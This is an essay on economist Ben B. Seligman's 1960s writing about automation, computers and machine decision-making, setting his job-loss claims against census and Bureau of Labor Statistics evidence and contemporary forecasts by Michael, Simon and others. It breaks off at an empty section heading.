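# Ben B. Seligman on computers, cybernation and machine decision-making in the 1960s

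## Seligman, his book and the meaning of cybernation

Ben B. Seligman (1912–1970) was an American economist and trade-union researcher who wrote about the effects of automation and computers on work and society. His main book on the subject is *Most Notorious Victory: Man in an Age of Automation* (1966). He held that the computer was removing jobs from both factories and offices, that it took meaning out of the work that remained, and that its promoters were using calculation where moral judgment was needed.

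The last of these charges is the most distinctive. In the magazine Partisan Review, Seligman (1966) described "a new breed of utopians" made up of scientists, engineers, systems men, computer experts and corporate oligarchs. He thought their purpose was to control other people. In his view, they ignored human consequences because they wanted only reliability, and humans are "notoriously unreliable". He allowed that human complexity might yet defeat them.

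The fullest account of Seligman's career is Donald Stabile's *Automation, workers and union decline* (2008). Stabile draws partly on memories of Seligman's seminar in the fall of 1970, so his account is a friendly one. Seligman came to automation fairly late. He had published nothing on its effects on workers when the United Auto Workers hired him in 1956 as an analyst of international affairs. After about a year he moved to the Retail Clerks International Association, the union of store employees, and ran its education and research department from 1957 to 1965.

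One of Seligman's first projects at the union involved a computer. By September 1957 he was writing to the union's president about an IBM system for analyzing contracts, and he went on to build a computerized database of the agreements that the union's locals had negotiated. Although he was a critic of computers, he had used one for office work, on the sort of material that clerks would otherwise have searched by hand.

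Seligman also followed automation in stores. In December 1959 he warned the president about a new checkout device he had read about in the Wall Street Journal, and by July 1960 he had a 27-page report on automation in retailing. Stores were then using automation mainly for record-keeping and stock control. Seligman looked ahead to grocery stores where a machine would scan purchases at the counter without a cashier, and he had no doubt that shoppers would get used to it. In 1965 he became professor of economics at the University of Massachusetts in Amherst and director of its new labor center, which at last gave him time to write a long book.

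Seligman called himself an institutionalist. Institutional economics, the school that followed Thorstein Veblen and John R. Commons, studies how changing institutions (firms, unions, laws, the habits of business) shape economic behavior. Its members distrusted theories that start from fixed assumptions and deduce the rest. By his own account, Seligman valued theory more than most of them did, but in the foreword to his 1962 history of economic thought he declared little sympathy for "efforts to make economics a matter of purely analytical technique". Miller singled out the remark in *A Guide to Economic Thinking*, a 1964 review of that history. It foreshadows Seligman's later attack on computerized reason, though in 1962 his target was other economists.

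Seligman departed from Veblen on how machines affect workers. Veblen thought that working with machinery trained people to reason in terms of impersonal cause and effect, and that this would lead them to question their money-minded employers. In Stabile's reading, Seligman rejected this view because it treats workers as passive material shaped by machines. Seligman took the idea of alienation from Marx, by which he meant workers' loss of control over their work and of meaning in it.

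Stabile objects to Seligman's borrowing from Marx because Marx traced alienation to the worker's separation from control over the means of production, whereas Seligman traced it to the technology and the way it organizes the job. Seligman blamed the machine for much of what a stricter Marxist would have blamed on its owner, so his theory gives workers no way to question the social relations behind the machine.

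### The book

The Free Press of New York published *Most Notorious Victory* in 1966. The book has 441 pages, with notes on pages 405 to 431, and cost $7.95. One review was headed *Man Vs. Computer* (1967), so at least one journal took the computer to be the book's real subject.

The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote the foreword. According to Akst's *Automation Anxiety*, Heilbroner had argued in 1965 that machines had already transformed farming and manufacturing and were starting to take over the skills of office workers, and that human labor was gradually becoming redundant. Akst considers Seligman even more pessimistic, citing three of his chapter titles, "A Babel of Calculators", "Work Without Men" and "The Trauma We Await".

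The order of the chapters can be partly reconstructed from Stabile, who is interested in labor and describes eight of them. The first three are a history of technology from ancient times to mass production. Chapter 4 gives cases where automation had made headway, including the use of computers in factories. It describes numerical controls that guide a machine tool better than the machinist did, and without him, and computer technology that turns separate manufacturing steps into one continuous process. Chapter 6 deals with the workers, including those in automated offices. Chapter 7 covers the response of the unions, chapter 8 covers that of the government, and chapter 11 returns to alienation and the history of attitudes to work. Stabile does not describe chapters 5, 9 and 10. Judging by its title, "A Babel of Calculators" is the chapter on computers proper, but neither Stabile nor Akst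 gives its number.

Neither of them gives a source for the book's title. The closest thing to an explanation is in the Partisan Review piece of the same year, where Seligman wrote that once arithmetic replaces conscience "the victor must be he who seizes the ethic of efficiency". The notorious victory would then be that of efficiency. This reading fits the book well enough, but it is a guess.

### Automation: the Ford engine plant

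Automation here means production in which machines regulate their own operation, with little or no human attendance. Seligman's first known description of it is a seven-page memorandum he wrote on April 17, 1957, for Victor Reuther of the auto workers' union. The memorandum begins with Ford's engine plant in Cleveland.

Machine tools there carried out more than 500 boring, drilling, milling and similar operations without human help. Engineers had synchronized the operations so that the whole line moved at one pace. They had also worked out how many cycles each tool would last and set the machines to run for that number, so nobody had to watch until a tool needed changing.

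According to Stabile, Seligman reported that in one part of the line 25 men did work that had taken 117 under the old method. That is a cut of 79 percent, so each remaining man accounted for about 4.7 times as much work as before.

The second figure is far more dramatic. In the operation that made rocker arm supports (a small engine part), five workers at two machines had produced 38 pieces an hour. After automation one worker produced 750. Per worker:

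- before: 38 ÷ 5 = 7.6 pieces an hour, or nearly eight minutes of labor per piece
- after: 750 pieces an hour, or 4.8 seconds of labor per piece

Output per worker therefore rose by a factor of 750 ÷ 7.6, which is about 99. (Output of the operation as a whole rose less, by a factor of about 20, because there was now one worker where there had been five.)

The figure of 99 is for a single operation, while 4.7 covers a stretch of the line and is probably the better guide to what happened to the plant's workforce. Neither includes the labor of building and maintaining the new machines. Seligman knew that this mattered, since the list of questions at the end of his memorandum starts with the high cost of installation and maintenance. The list also includes the long-range effect on the market for output. At the new rate one worker could turn out the old hourly total in about three minutes, so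 the number of workers the operation needed would depend on how many engines Ford could sell.

### What the computer added

The machines on the Cleveland line repeated a fixed sequence on a schedule that engineers had set in advance, so nothing in this description requires a computer. A computer adds the handling of information, and with it some of the decision-making.

Donald Michael (1962) coined the word "cybernation" to cover both automation and computers. It appears in a footnote to *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest*, a pamphlet published by the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California. Michael had grown tired of writing "automation and computers", and he derived the new word from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's name for the study of communication and control in humans and machines. Automation in the ordinary sense meant "devices that automatically perform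 sensing and motor tasks", the work of eyes and hands. Computers were devices that very rapidly perform "routine or complex logical and decision-making tasks". Both replaced human capacities or improved on them.

Michael put the two classes on a continuum, with machines that make objects at one end and machines that analyze complex data at the other. Mixed systems fell in the middle. In an oil refinery, for example, instruments feed readings to a computer, which interprets them and adjusts the process.

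The information-processing side of cybernation was already reaching Seligman's own industry. Michael quotes the case of Grayson-Robinson, a chain of clothing stores. Every day the stores sent punched tags from the goods they had sold to a central office, which converted them to cards for a computer. The office had received and summarized about 60 percent of a week's sales data by the end of that week, and the rest came in on Monday morning. By Wednesday afternoon the computer had finished its reports on which styles were selling, by department and price, and which stock was not selling at all. The cards now held much of what a stock clerk and a buyer's assistant used to know, though no machine in the system made any goods.

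Michael also thought that the change went beyond replacing a man with a machine, because firms would redesign the product and the process to suit the machines. Electronics manufacturers, for example, had automated by switching to printed circuits, which need no wiring, rather than by inventing a robot to do the hand wiring.

Other writers used the new word more narrowly. For Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, automation meant machines that correct themselves by feedback, and cybernation meant connecting such machines to computers so that they could respond to an almost unlimited range of circumstances. A computer that only prints a payroll counts as cybernation in Michael's sense but not in Harrington's. The narrower sense, automation joined to computers so that machines also handle information and decisions, is more useful for distinguishing factory from office. Seligman himself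 used the terms carelessly, and in 1964 he treated "automation, mechanization, cybernation" as interchangeable names for "the new technology".

That phrase comes from "Automation and the State", which he published in Commentary in June 1964. The article also gives computers a family tree in the style of Genesis. It starts in 1944 with Mark I, an electromechanical machine with over 760,000 parts and 500 miles of wire. Mark I "begat" ENIAC, the first electronic computer, under pressure from the needs of ballistics. ENIAC had a small memory, and its operators had to rewire it for every new problem. ENIAC begat EDVAC with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. EDVAC had a larger memory and used binary numbers, and it begat EDSAC, which held both instructions and data in its memory. Seligman then lists many more machines (RAYDAC is "a second cousin to UNIVAC I") before reaching a third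 generation with magnetic thin-film memories and miniature components.

The joke has a serious point. When a computer's instructions are stored in memory alongside the data, its task can be changed by loading a new program, without rewiring. The same computer can do the payroll in the morning and the inventory in the afternoon. The Cleveland machine tools lacked this flexibility. It is a large part of why a device built for ballistics could end up in an insurance office.

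Seligman wrote that Mark I took a third of a second to add or subtract and "an unconscionable one-and-one-half seconds" to compute a logarithm to twenty decimal places, compared with "several millionths of a second" for the machines of 1964. If the modern figure refers to addition, computers became roughly 50,000 to 100,000 times faster in twenty years. The logarithm figure looks wrong, and Seligman may have meant minutes. In a second and a half, Mark I could do only four or five additions, which is hardly enough to compute a logarithm to twenty decimal places.

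Seligman counted 20,000 computers in use in the United States by 1963 and expected another 5,000 by 1965. He also cited a government estimate that the new technology had eliminated over a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959.

### "The Triple Revolution"

Seligman had already taken a public side when that article appeared. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a statement about cybernation, nuclear weapons and civil rights, which Seligman signed as research director of the Retail Clerks. The committee shared a Santa Barbara post-office box with the Center that had published Michael's pamphlet. According to *The Triple Revolution*, a notice in *Dissent*, the socialist magazine to which Seligman often contributed, the drafters were W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science publisher Gerard Piel and the economist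 Robert Theobald. Heilbroner, Harrington and the chemist Linus Pauling also signed.

The signers claimed that computers joined to self-regulating machines were creating almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less human labor. Since most people could get goods only by earning a wage, they argued, the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and a permanent class of the jobless and poor was forming amid potential abundance. They asked the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a right.

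Seligman continued to support a guaranteed income. In *Commentary* three months later, he asked why people unlikely ever to work again should not simply receive enough money to live decently. Stabile reports that in *Most Notorious Victory* a guaranteed annual income was the best government plan Seligman could find. The statement's optimism suits him less well. Its signers wanted the "planned expansion of cybernation" and expected it, under democratic control, to free people from pointless toil. Their warning that Americans might be letting "an efficient and dehumanized community" emerge by default sounds much more like the Seligman of 1966.

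Not everyone on the left believed there was an emergency. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought the fear of mass idleness was mistaken. He answered Seligman in *The Automation Bogy*, published in Dissent, and put him among the "criers of alarm", along with Michael and Heilbroner.

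## Computers in the office: lost jobs and changed work

Office automation is the use of computers for clerical work such as filing, billing, payroll and accounts. Seligman thought it was destroying clerks' jobs and making the remaining ones worse. The best early evidence on these jobs comes from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics study, *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960). Bureau staff visited 20 large private offices that had each run a big computer for at least a year by mid-1957.

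### What the machine took over

In all but one of the offices, staff were already processing data on punched-card machines when the computer arrived. Companies first used it for their largest and most repetitive jobs: payroll, insurance premiums, customers' bills and stock control. Several manufacturers then used it for reports on sales and production costs.

More than 80 percent of the employees affected had been posting entries, checking and maintaining records, filing, calculating, or running punched-card and similar machines. Few had been secretaries or had handled correspondence. One manufacturer's office had taken five days to prepare a payroll for 2,000 people. With the computer, it took two days to prepare one for 4,000. An insurance company stopped using 104 punched-card machines and 2.5 million cards a month.

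The changeover to computers took nearly three years on average. A few managers spent about 16 months working out whether a computer would pay, and the company then waited about 15 months for delivery while it wrote procedures and chose programmers. Some offices then ran the old and new methods side by side for months. Most offices used this time to fill fewer vacancies.

The affected units had about 2,800 employees. A year after the computer arrived, employment in them had fallen by about 25 percent, or some 700 jobs, but the companies had laid off only nine people. Close to a sixth of the original staff had quit, retired, died or gone on leave, and others had moved elsewhere in the office. Turnover among clerks was already high. A 1958 report described in Economist Writing Every Day's *Automation report from 1958* (2022) attributed this to young women leaving work when they married or had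 children.

Seligman wrote in 1964 of file clerks and accountants "whose positions evaporate every time a computer enters an office". This is fairly accurate about the positions, but most of the people in them did not lose their livelihoods, at least in these companies. The people harmed were applicants whom the companies would otherwise have hired, and layoff figures do not include them.

Weinberg warned against generalizing because the companies were among the largest in the country, most were in growing industries, and times were good. The units affected held only about 5 percent of the offices' staff, and managers planned to computerize more. Total employment at the 17 offices that had figures rose by 7 percent between 1953 and 1957, while clerical employment nationally rose by 15 percent. That looks like slower growth rather than a collapse in jobs, though four of the 17 offices shrank.

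### The jobs that were left

The management writer Peter Drucker expected automation to bring more skilled jobs, a view Seligman disputes in his book. The 20 offices did create such jobs, at the top of the office pay scale, but only 52 of the 915 people who held them came from the units whose work the computer had taken over. The typical programmer was a man between 25 and 34 with some college education, and the companies chose few women or older workers.

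The average grade of office work also rose slightly, partly because abolishing the worst-paid routine jobs raises the average grade of those that remain, even if nobody does more skilled work than before. But the grades don't support Seligman's darker picture, since almost none of the clerks in the affected units had dropped to a lower grade and close to a third had moved to a higher one, though some of them would have done so anyway.

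Computers of the period could process figures quickly once they were on cards or tape, but somebody had to put them there by hand, at a keyboard. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, assembled census figures showing about 75,000 keypunch operators in the United States in 1950 and 290,000 in 1970. The 1970 figure was more than twice the number of people operating computers and their attached equipment that year, which was 125,000.

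Seligman claims that "automation tends to generate" its own pathology in this work. According to Stabile, Seligman cites one study (pp. 217–221) in which workers in automated offices tended to be more ill-tempered and more prone to illness, and another in which working relations there had begun to resemble those of a factory floor. Stabile names neither study and does not say how many workers the researchers observed, whether they compared them with clerks in ordinary offices, or whether they followed the same people before and after the computer came. The last point matters most, because office workers tend to be irritable during a changeover, and ill temper in the first year would not show that the finished system causes it.

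Weinberg cites three studies of office workers' attitudes from 1955 to 1959, one of them in a medium-sized insurance company. Seligman may have used one of these studies, but there is no evidence that he did. The Bureau itself collected no data on attitudes.

It did record that fourteen of the 20 companies ran their computers on more than one shift, and six of those ran three. Several said that so large an investment gave them a strong reason to keep the machine running, which is also why factories have shifts.

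Zócalo Public Square's *How 'Automation' Made America Work Harder* quotes Mary Roberge, who worked for a large Massachusetts insurance company in the 1950s for $47.50 a week. The clerks there "stamped, punched, and endlessly filed and refiled IBM cards", with strict limits on bathroom breaks and no coffee breaks. Another insurance clerk complained that the work was now all about speed. This is recognizably the kind of office Seligman had in mind, but computers were not solely responsible for Roberge's working conditions, since offices used punched cards long before they had computers. The essay is also openly polemical, arguing that "automation" was always a name for squeezing workers.

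Seligman concluded that automation intensified alienation. The sociologist Robert Blauner had argued the reverse. Blauner studied factory workers, and his hopeful case was the chemical plant, where operators monitor a continuous process and have some freedom in how they do it. A keypunch operator has no such freedom. Both men could be right about the jobs they considered, in which case neither conclusion holds for automation in general.

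Seligman had encountered the question of control earlier, in his 1960 report on retailing. He noted that automated cash registers had cut the time needed to serve a customer by a third, which would let two cashiers do the till work of three. He complained that trade writers on the subject had overlooked people who had spent decades in the business. He also quoted a retailing executive who thought automatic retailing "takes the fun out of work" for salesclerks. The executive said that people like to feel in control of an operation, that even making mistakes gives them a sense of importance, and that they become restless or listless when the system gets too automatic.

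This is one executive's impression, though executives had little reason to invent it. The salesclerks' problem, having too little to decide, also differs from that of the insurance clerks, who complained of having too much to do, too fast. Seligman's idea of alienation covers both, since in each case the worker has lost control of the job.

### Counting the lost jobs

Seligman relied on national figures for the scale of the losses. In Commentary in June 1964, he put job losses at 200,000 a year and counted 20,000 computers, ten times the Bureau's estimate for early 1959.

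It is not clear where Seligman got the figure of 200,000 a year. In *Commentary* it follows a table on the sources of employment growth, but it cannot be derived from that table. The government's estimate of over a million manufacturing jobs lost between 1953 and 1959 works out at about 170,000 a year or a little more, which is close. But in *Dissent* the next winter, in a passage reprinted in Harry's Place's *From the Vaults*, he described 200,000 a year as a Labor Department forecast of manufacturing job losses up to 1972. In both articles he objected that the figure left out file clerks and accountants, but he gave no number for them.

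The Dissent article also passes on a much gloomier private estimate of 40,000 jobs a week, or two million a year. At this rate, Seligman wrote, the work force would be gone by 1999. (The division is correct. About 70 million Americans had jobs in 1964, and two million a year would use them up in 34 or 35 years.)

Two million is suspiciously close to a figure in his own 1964 sum. He took the rise in productivity since 1960, 3.6 percent a year, and a private labor force of 60 million:

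- jobs to replace each year: 3.6 percent of 60 million, or about 2.1 million
- jobs for young people entering the labor force: 1.5 million
- total: about 3.6 million, or 6 percent of 60 million

Output is the number of workers times output per worker. If output per worker grows by 3.6 percent a year and the number of workers has to grow by 2.5 percent (1.5 million out of 60 million) to keep unemployment where it is, then output has to grow by a factor of 1.036 × 1.025 = 1.062, or about 6 percent a year.

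The arithmetic is correct. The 2.1 million is the number of jobs that would disappear if output stayed the same for a year while productivity rose, rather than a count of observed job losses.

The private estimate of two million may well be the same calculation, with the growth of output left out.

### Simon and the automation commission

In his reply in Dissent, Simon mocked the idea of a future in which people must choose between eating to the point of vomiting and droning through unwanted leisure. He thought liberals had more urgent business. In a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books answering Heilbroner, he agreed that machines had displaced workers from farms and factories, but not from the labor market as a whole. After half a century of rapid technical progress, he argued, unemployment was below 4 percent and falling. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology,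 determine the level of employment.

Simon and Seligman expected similar rates of progress but disagreed about whether people would be able to buy what the machines produced. Simon expected average income to be $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046. This doubling every 20 years is growth of about 3.5 percent a year, almost exactly Seligman's figure for productivity.

By then Congress had asked the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to look into the matter. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther of the auto workers and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on demand growing too slowly, and said an extra 0.4 percentage points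 of growth a year would have stopped the rise in unemployment.

The commission made a calculation similar to Seligman's and got a lower figure. It expected productivity in the whole economy to grow by 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, with a small deduction for shorter hours, so output had to grow by somewhat more than 4 percent a year. Seligman had used a high rate of productivity growth from three years in the private economy, and had assumed that private employers would have to absorb all the new workers.

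Events favored the commission. Output grew by about 4.6 percent a year from 1960 to 1965. By Seligman's reckoning unemployment should have climbed by more than a percentage point a year, but it fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent. He had compared measures such as the 1964 tax cut to "trying to light a match to Antarctica", and the commission's chairman gave tax cuts and other fiscal policies the credit for the improvement. (From 1966 the Vietnam War makes the test less clean.)

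The evidence better supported his narrower point, that general prosperity might not reach everyone. In 1964 unemployment ranged from 2.7 to 17.8 percent across age groups, and there were 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs in 1966 than at the end of the Korean War. The commission recommended public jobs for the hard-core unemployed and a floor under family incomes, which was close to what Seligman wanted.

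A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 thought the report had avoided the hard question. The number of horses in the United States grew until 1910, when there were about twenty million. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced them, and no amount of government spending on oats would have saved their jobs. The reviewer did not expect a democracy to let this happen to people. But if machines do more and more tasks better and more cheaply, workers lose bargaining power to the owners of the machines, and higher total demand does not determine how the two divide the income. This argument supports Seligman's guaranteed income better than his own calculation does.

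### The clerks after 1960

Seligman's complaint that nobody was counting the clerks can be checked against the census. These are Hunt and Hunt's figures, in thousands, adjusted for changes in the way the census classified occupations:

| Occupation | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clerical workers | 6,876 | 9,575 | 13,856 | 19,119 |
| File clerks | 118 | 152 | 383 | 316 |
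| Bookkeepers | 744 | 973 | 1,633 | 1,804 |
| Secretaries | 1,006 | 1,539 | 2,876 | 4,058 |
| Stenographers | 429 | 283 | 136 | 92 |
| Tabulating machine operators | 10 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| Cashiers | 252 | 510 | 885 | 1,654 |

Seligman used file clerks as an example of lost office jobs, but their number multiplied by two and a half in the decade when he was writing. The number of cashiers, whom he expected a scanner to replace, more than tripled between 1960 and 1980. The clearest job losses were among people who operated only one type of machine, such as the tabulator, and among stenographers, whose work was partly taken over by dictation equipment.

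One reason for the growth is that managers asked for more information when it became cheaper. Eight of the Bureau's 20 offices were already producing reports they had never had before. A manager quoted by Zócalo Public Square complained in the late 1950s that paperwork was breaking all records and there were just as many clerks as ever.

Clerical employment rose, but it might have risen more without computers. Hunt and Hunt tried to separate the causes of its growth from 1972 to 1982, when it rose by about 4 million. They attributed about 3 million of the new jobs to the growth of the economy, 600,000 to the faster growth of industries that employ many clerks, and at most 450,000 to a rise in the proportion of clerks within industries. The last figure would have been negative if computers had been eliminating clerical work faster than managers found new work for clerks.

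Finance had a reputation as the most advanced user of office automation. Banks and insurers needed fewer clerks relative to their size, much as Seligman had said they would, but the growth of the business outweighed this effect by more than six to one.

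## Computerized management and the claims for thinking machines

By the early 1960s some companies that had bought computers for payroll and billing were also using them for decisions that managers or senior clerks had previously made. Usually a person worked out a rule in advance, and a program only applied it to the latest figures and printed the result, such as a purchase order.

Herbert Simon supplied the standard vocabulary for kinds of decisions in 1960. A programmed decision is a routine choice that a fixed procedure can settle, such as when to reorder office supplies. A nonprogrammed decision is a new or ill-defined choice that has no ready procedure. Simon borrowed the word "program" from computing, but the term also covers decisions a clerk makes by following a manual. He saw the two kinds as the ends of a range. A company's first decision to open a plant abroad is nonprogrammed,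 but by the tenth plant it may well have a checklist, which makes the decision more programmed.

Operations research, the mathematical planning of operations, increased the number of programmed decisions by finding procedures for choices that had lacked them. Artificial intelligence research aimed at unprogrammed decisions.

### Deciding how much to order

Choosing the size of a stock order is a typical programmed decision. Suppose, in an example that is not Seligman's, that a company sells 1,200 units of a part a year at a steady rate. Each order costs $25 in paperwork and handling, whatever its size, and keeping one unit in stock for a year costs $6. Larger orders reduce the yearly cost of paperwork and handling but increase the cost of storage.

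If the company orders Q units at a time, it places 1,200 ÷ Q orders a year. Its stock runs down steadily from Q to zero between deliveries, so on average it holds Q ÷ 2 units. The yearly cost in dollars is therefore

(1,200 ÷ Q) × 25 + (Q ÷ 2) × 6 = 30,000 ÷ Q + 3Q

The cost is lowest where its derivative, 3 − 30,000 ÷ Q², equals zero, which gives Q² = 10,000 and an order of 100 units. In general, the best order size is the square root of (2 × demand × cost per order ÷ holding cost), which here is √(2 × 1,200 × 25 ÷ 6) = 100.

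| Order size | Orders a year | Ordering cost | Holding cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | $600 | $150 | $750 |
| 100 | 12 | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| 200 | 6 | $150 | $600 | $750 |

The formula dates from 1913 and can be calculated by hand. A computer could apply it to every item in a warehouse, using last week's sales, and then print the orders. Michael mentions inventory records and automatically printed stock orders among the regular uses of computers in 1962.

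People still had to supply the goal, which here is the lowest total of two costs. This is the wrong goal if running out of the part would stop an assembly line, because the formula has no term for the stoppage. People also had to supply the cost figures. The $6 includes what the company could have earned on the money tied up in stock, and somebody had to choose that rate of return. Somebody also had to decide to trust the rule, which assumes steady sales, and to notice when sales stopped being steady.

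Mistakes in the cost figures do less damage than one might expect. If the true holding cost is $24, the best order is 50 units, at a total cost of $1,200 a year. A company that goes on ordering 100 pays $1,500, so a fourfold error in the holding cost has raised its total cost by 25 percent. The damage has no such limit when the goal leaves out something important.

Seligman made this kind of complaint about factories in *Most Notorious Victory*. According to Stabile, he wrote that automation had "countervailing costs" that never entered the economic calculation, and he was thinking of the people who used to work in industry. In the ordering example, part of the $25 is a clerk's wages, which enter the formula only as an expense to keep down.

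### The forecast for middle managers

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published the forecast "Management in the 1980's" in the Harvard Business Review. They argued that computers and mathematical methods would shift planning from middle managers to specialists and top executives, just as Frederick Taylor's followers in scientific management had shifted it from factory workers to engineers. They predicted that many middle-management jobs would become more routine and lose status, while a few would move up into the top group. They also expected large companies to centralize again, since these companies had delegated decisions partly because no head office could handle all the information.

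Michael's version was more drastic. He gave middle managers their own section in his discussion of unemployment, and he expected that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would do "a credible job of original thinking", judged by the thinking expected of "most middle-level people". He thought computers would appeal to those at the top by keeping them informed about events and the probable consequences of each choice, and by freeing them from petty distractions. A smaller staff would also mean less trouble with coffee breaks, union negotiations and human error. In Time's *The Cybernated Generation*, he predicted a small, almost separate society of people in rapport with advanced computers, who would train from childhood as intensively as ballerinas.

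Leavitt returned to the question nine years after his forecast, in a chapter he wrote with David Klahr for Myers's *The Impact of Computers on Management* (1967). Computers had changed many routine jobs at the lower levels but had hardly affected top managers. Their effect on middle managers was unclear. More decisions involved computers, and information seemed to be becoming more centralized, but middle line managers had certainly not been "swept away". Leavitt's forecast was for the 1980s, so 1967 was early to judge it, but a quarter of the two decades covered by Michael's forecast had already passed.

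In a November 1965 exchange with Michael in The New York Review of Books, the sociologist Daniel Bell cited a Labor Department study of new machines and processes likely to matter over the next ten years. Of the 36 industries it covered, the study did not mention computers for 16 and mentioned only office uses for another six. Bell took this as evidence against Michael's "apocalyptic vision", which is fair as far as the speed of change goes. But it also means that the department expected computers to be useful outside the office in 14 industries, a considerable number for a machine barely twenty years old.

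### "Total systems"

Computer promoters promised top executives a "total system", which was more ambitious than automatic ordering. This single computer system would supply every manager in a company with all the information he needed. *Lost In Translation* (Haigh, 2002) traces the idea to staff specialists who designed forms and office procedures for large companies and wanted more influence with top management. They called themselves "systems men", a label that also appears in Seligman's list of the "new breed of utopians".

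They presented the idea in 1959 at a small American Management Association conference. The lower levels of the system would process the payroll and bill customers, while the upper levels would give executives constantly updated forecasts and models of their company's position in the market. One early book described the result as a "totally automated, fully responsive, truly all-encompassing information system". In 1965 the computer maker Univac ran advertisements in Fortune and Business Week that compressed a company's sprawling organization chart into a single reel of tape. In the text, Univac offered to "painlessly" centralize control of decentralized operations.

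Some of this confidence came from air defense. SAGE, a network of military computers, gathered reports from many sources, displayed them on screens and helped to direct fighters toward Soviet bombers. The System Development Corporation, which had written the software, called itself "The Total Systems Company" on its letterhead. In 1959 it invited civilian companies to a conference, where its president said that business problems "should be amenable to a similar approach".

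Alan Rowe, one of the hosts, wanted to discover the "fundamental laws" of management by experimenting on simulated companies, because he could not see how to experiment on real ones. The guests had doubts. H. Ford Dickie of General Electric thought it foolish to wait ten years for a breakthrough when practical tools were already available, and asked for "smaller, cleaner projects". Warren Alberts of United Airlines tried comparing a business to a missile, but the comparison soon failed because the managers ride in the missile, the thrust comes largely from people, and nobody ever sees the real target. He suggested talking about management "information" instead of management "control".

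Neither man was hostile to computers. Dickie thought that techniques like those used on military systems were vital for General Electric, and Alberts believed that systems thinking would transform top management. Their doubts are therefore more credible than those of a manager protecting his job.

Alberts's missing target is another instance of the problem of the goal. Engineers designing a missile can trade range against accuracy because they know what the missile must do and can test whether it does. Haigh concludes that in corporate strategy nobody could figure out what the system was or how to represent its goals, and no company managed to build one of the grand integrated systems. Airlines did use the same kind of technology to computerize reservations, but these systems were enormously expensive and inflexible, and they ran operations without setting policy.

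The idea spread anyway. Haigh writes that within a decade the accepted role of the computer had changed, "rhetorically at least", from replacing clerks to serving as an information system at the heart of management. Seligman was writing his book when this talk was at its height. If he believed the advertisements, he was alarmed partly by a machine that no company had.

A total system might have disappointed its owners even if it had worked. In *Management Misinformation Systems*, Ackoff (1967) argued that five common assumptions made by designers were unjustified in many, if not most, cases. Two of these were that managers' main problem is a lack of relevant information and that a manager who has the information he needs will make better decisions. Exact figures for last week's sales of a part, for example, do not help a buyer who has chosen the wrong goal.

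Ackoff also rejected the assumption that a manager need not understand how his information system works. Norbert Wiener had warned, in a passage that Michael quotes, that a designer may no longer follow many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. The designer can still switch the machine off, but that only helps if he sees the trouble coming in time, and he may lack the information to do so. Wiener was writing about machines that learn, but a warehouse with ten thousand reorder rules that nobody has looked at for a year has a milder form of the same problem.

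Some writing for managers was less enthusiastic. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, an opinion piece in a management journal, answered yes if automation meant reacting faster to customers or using mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. But it said management would not be automated "by 1975 or ever" if that meant making every decision in advance and doing without business judgment. The prediction was correct for 1975, but nobody could have known whether it would always hold.

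### Machines that think

Formulas like the one for order sizes cannot handle nonprogrammed decisions, but Simon and his colleague Allen Newell thought heuristic programs could. A heuristic program searches only the promising possibilities, using what Klahr and Leavitt describe as good but not infallible guesses. A chess player does much the same, since there are far too many possible sequences of moves to check. Klahr and Leavitt added that we call this thinking when humans do it.

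In 1958 Newell and Simon wrote that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". They expected the range of problems open to machines to match that of the human mind "in the visible future". They also made four forecasts for the next ten years:

- a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
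- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs

In the late 1960s the chess and theorem forecasts looked foolish. No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997. The theorem forecast took even longer to come true, but AI systems have now discovered and proved important new theorems, several of them in 2026. The other two forecasts are harder to judge because they depend on whose music criticism and whose psychology one counts.

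Michael's evidence was more modest than Newell and Simon's. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a learning program for checkers could beat the man who had programmed it, and that chess programs played like fair amateurs. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron learned to recognize shapes it had been shown before, though nobody could predict how well it would do. Computers had also written mediocre television dramas by rearranging pieces of plot. These were real achievements, especially the checkers program, but they were all far short of the work of a middle manager.

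In 1983, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the ambition behind Newell and Simon's claim was as "absurd" as it had been 25 years before. He thought that little remained to be done by the standards Newell and Simon had used in 1958, but that the prospects were very dim if "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. This was a reasonable view of the machines of 1983, but his dismissal of the ambition has held up poorly.

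Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation* (1965), writing that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. They were not capable of this by 1985. Simon did not think such a capability implied mass unemployment, as he made clear in his reply to Seligman in *Dissent*. Bell explained how Simon could hold both views. Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. He expected employers to use machines where their advantage over people was greatest and to keep hiring people for other work, even if machines were better at everything.

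Simon's example was a computer a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. Bookkeepers should then become a smaller share of employees and stenographers a larger one. The ratios were imaginary, and during the 1960s the number of bookkeepers actually rose while the number of stenographers fell. This suggests how hard it is to guess which jobs a machine will take, even for someone who understands the machine very well, though it does not refute the principle.

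### "A Babel of Calculators"

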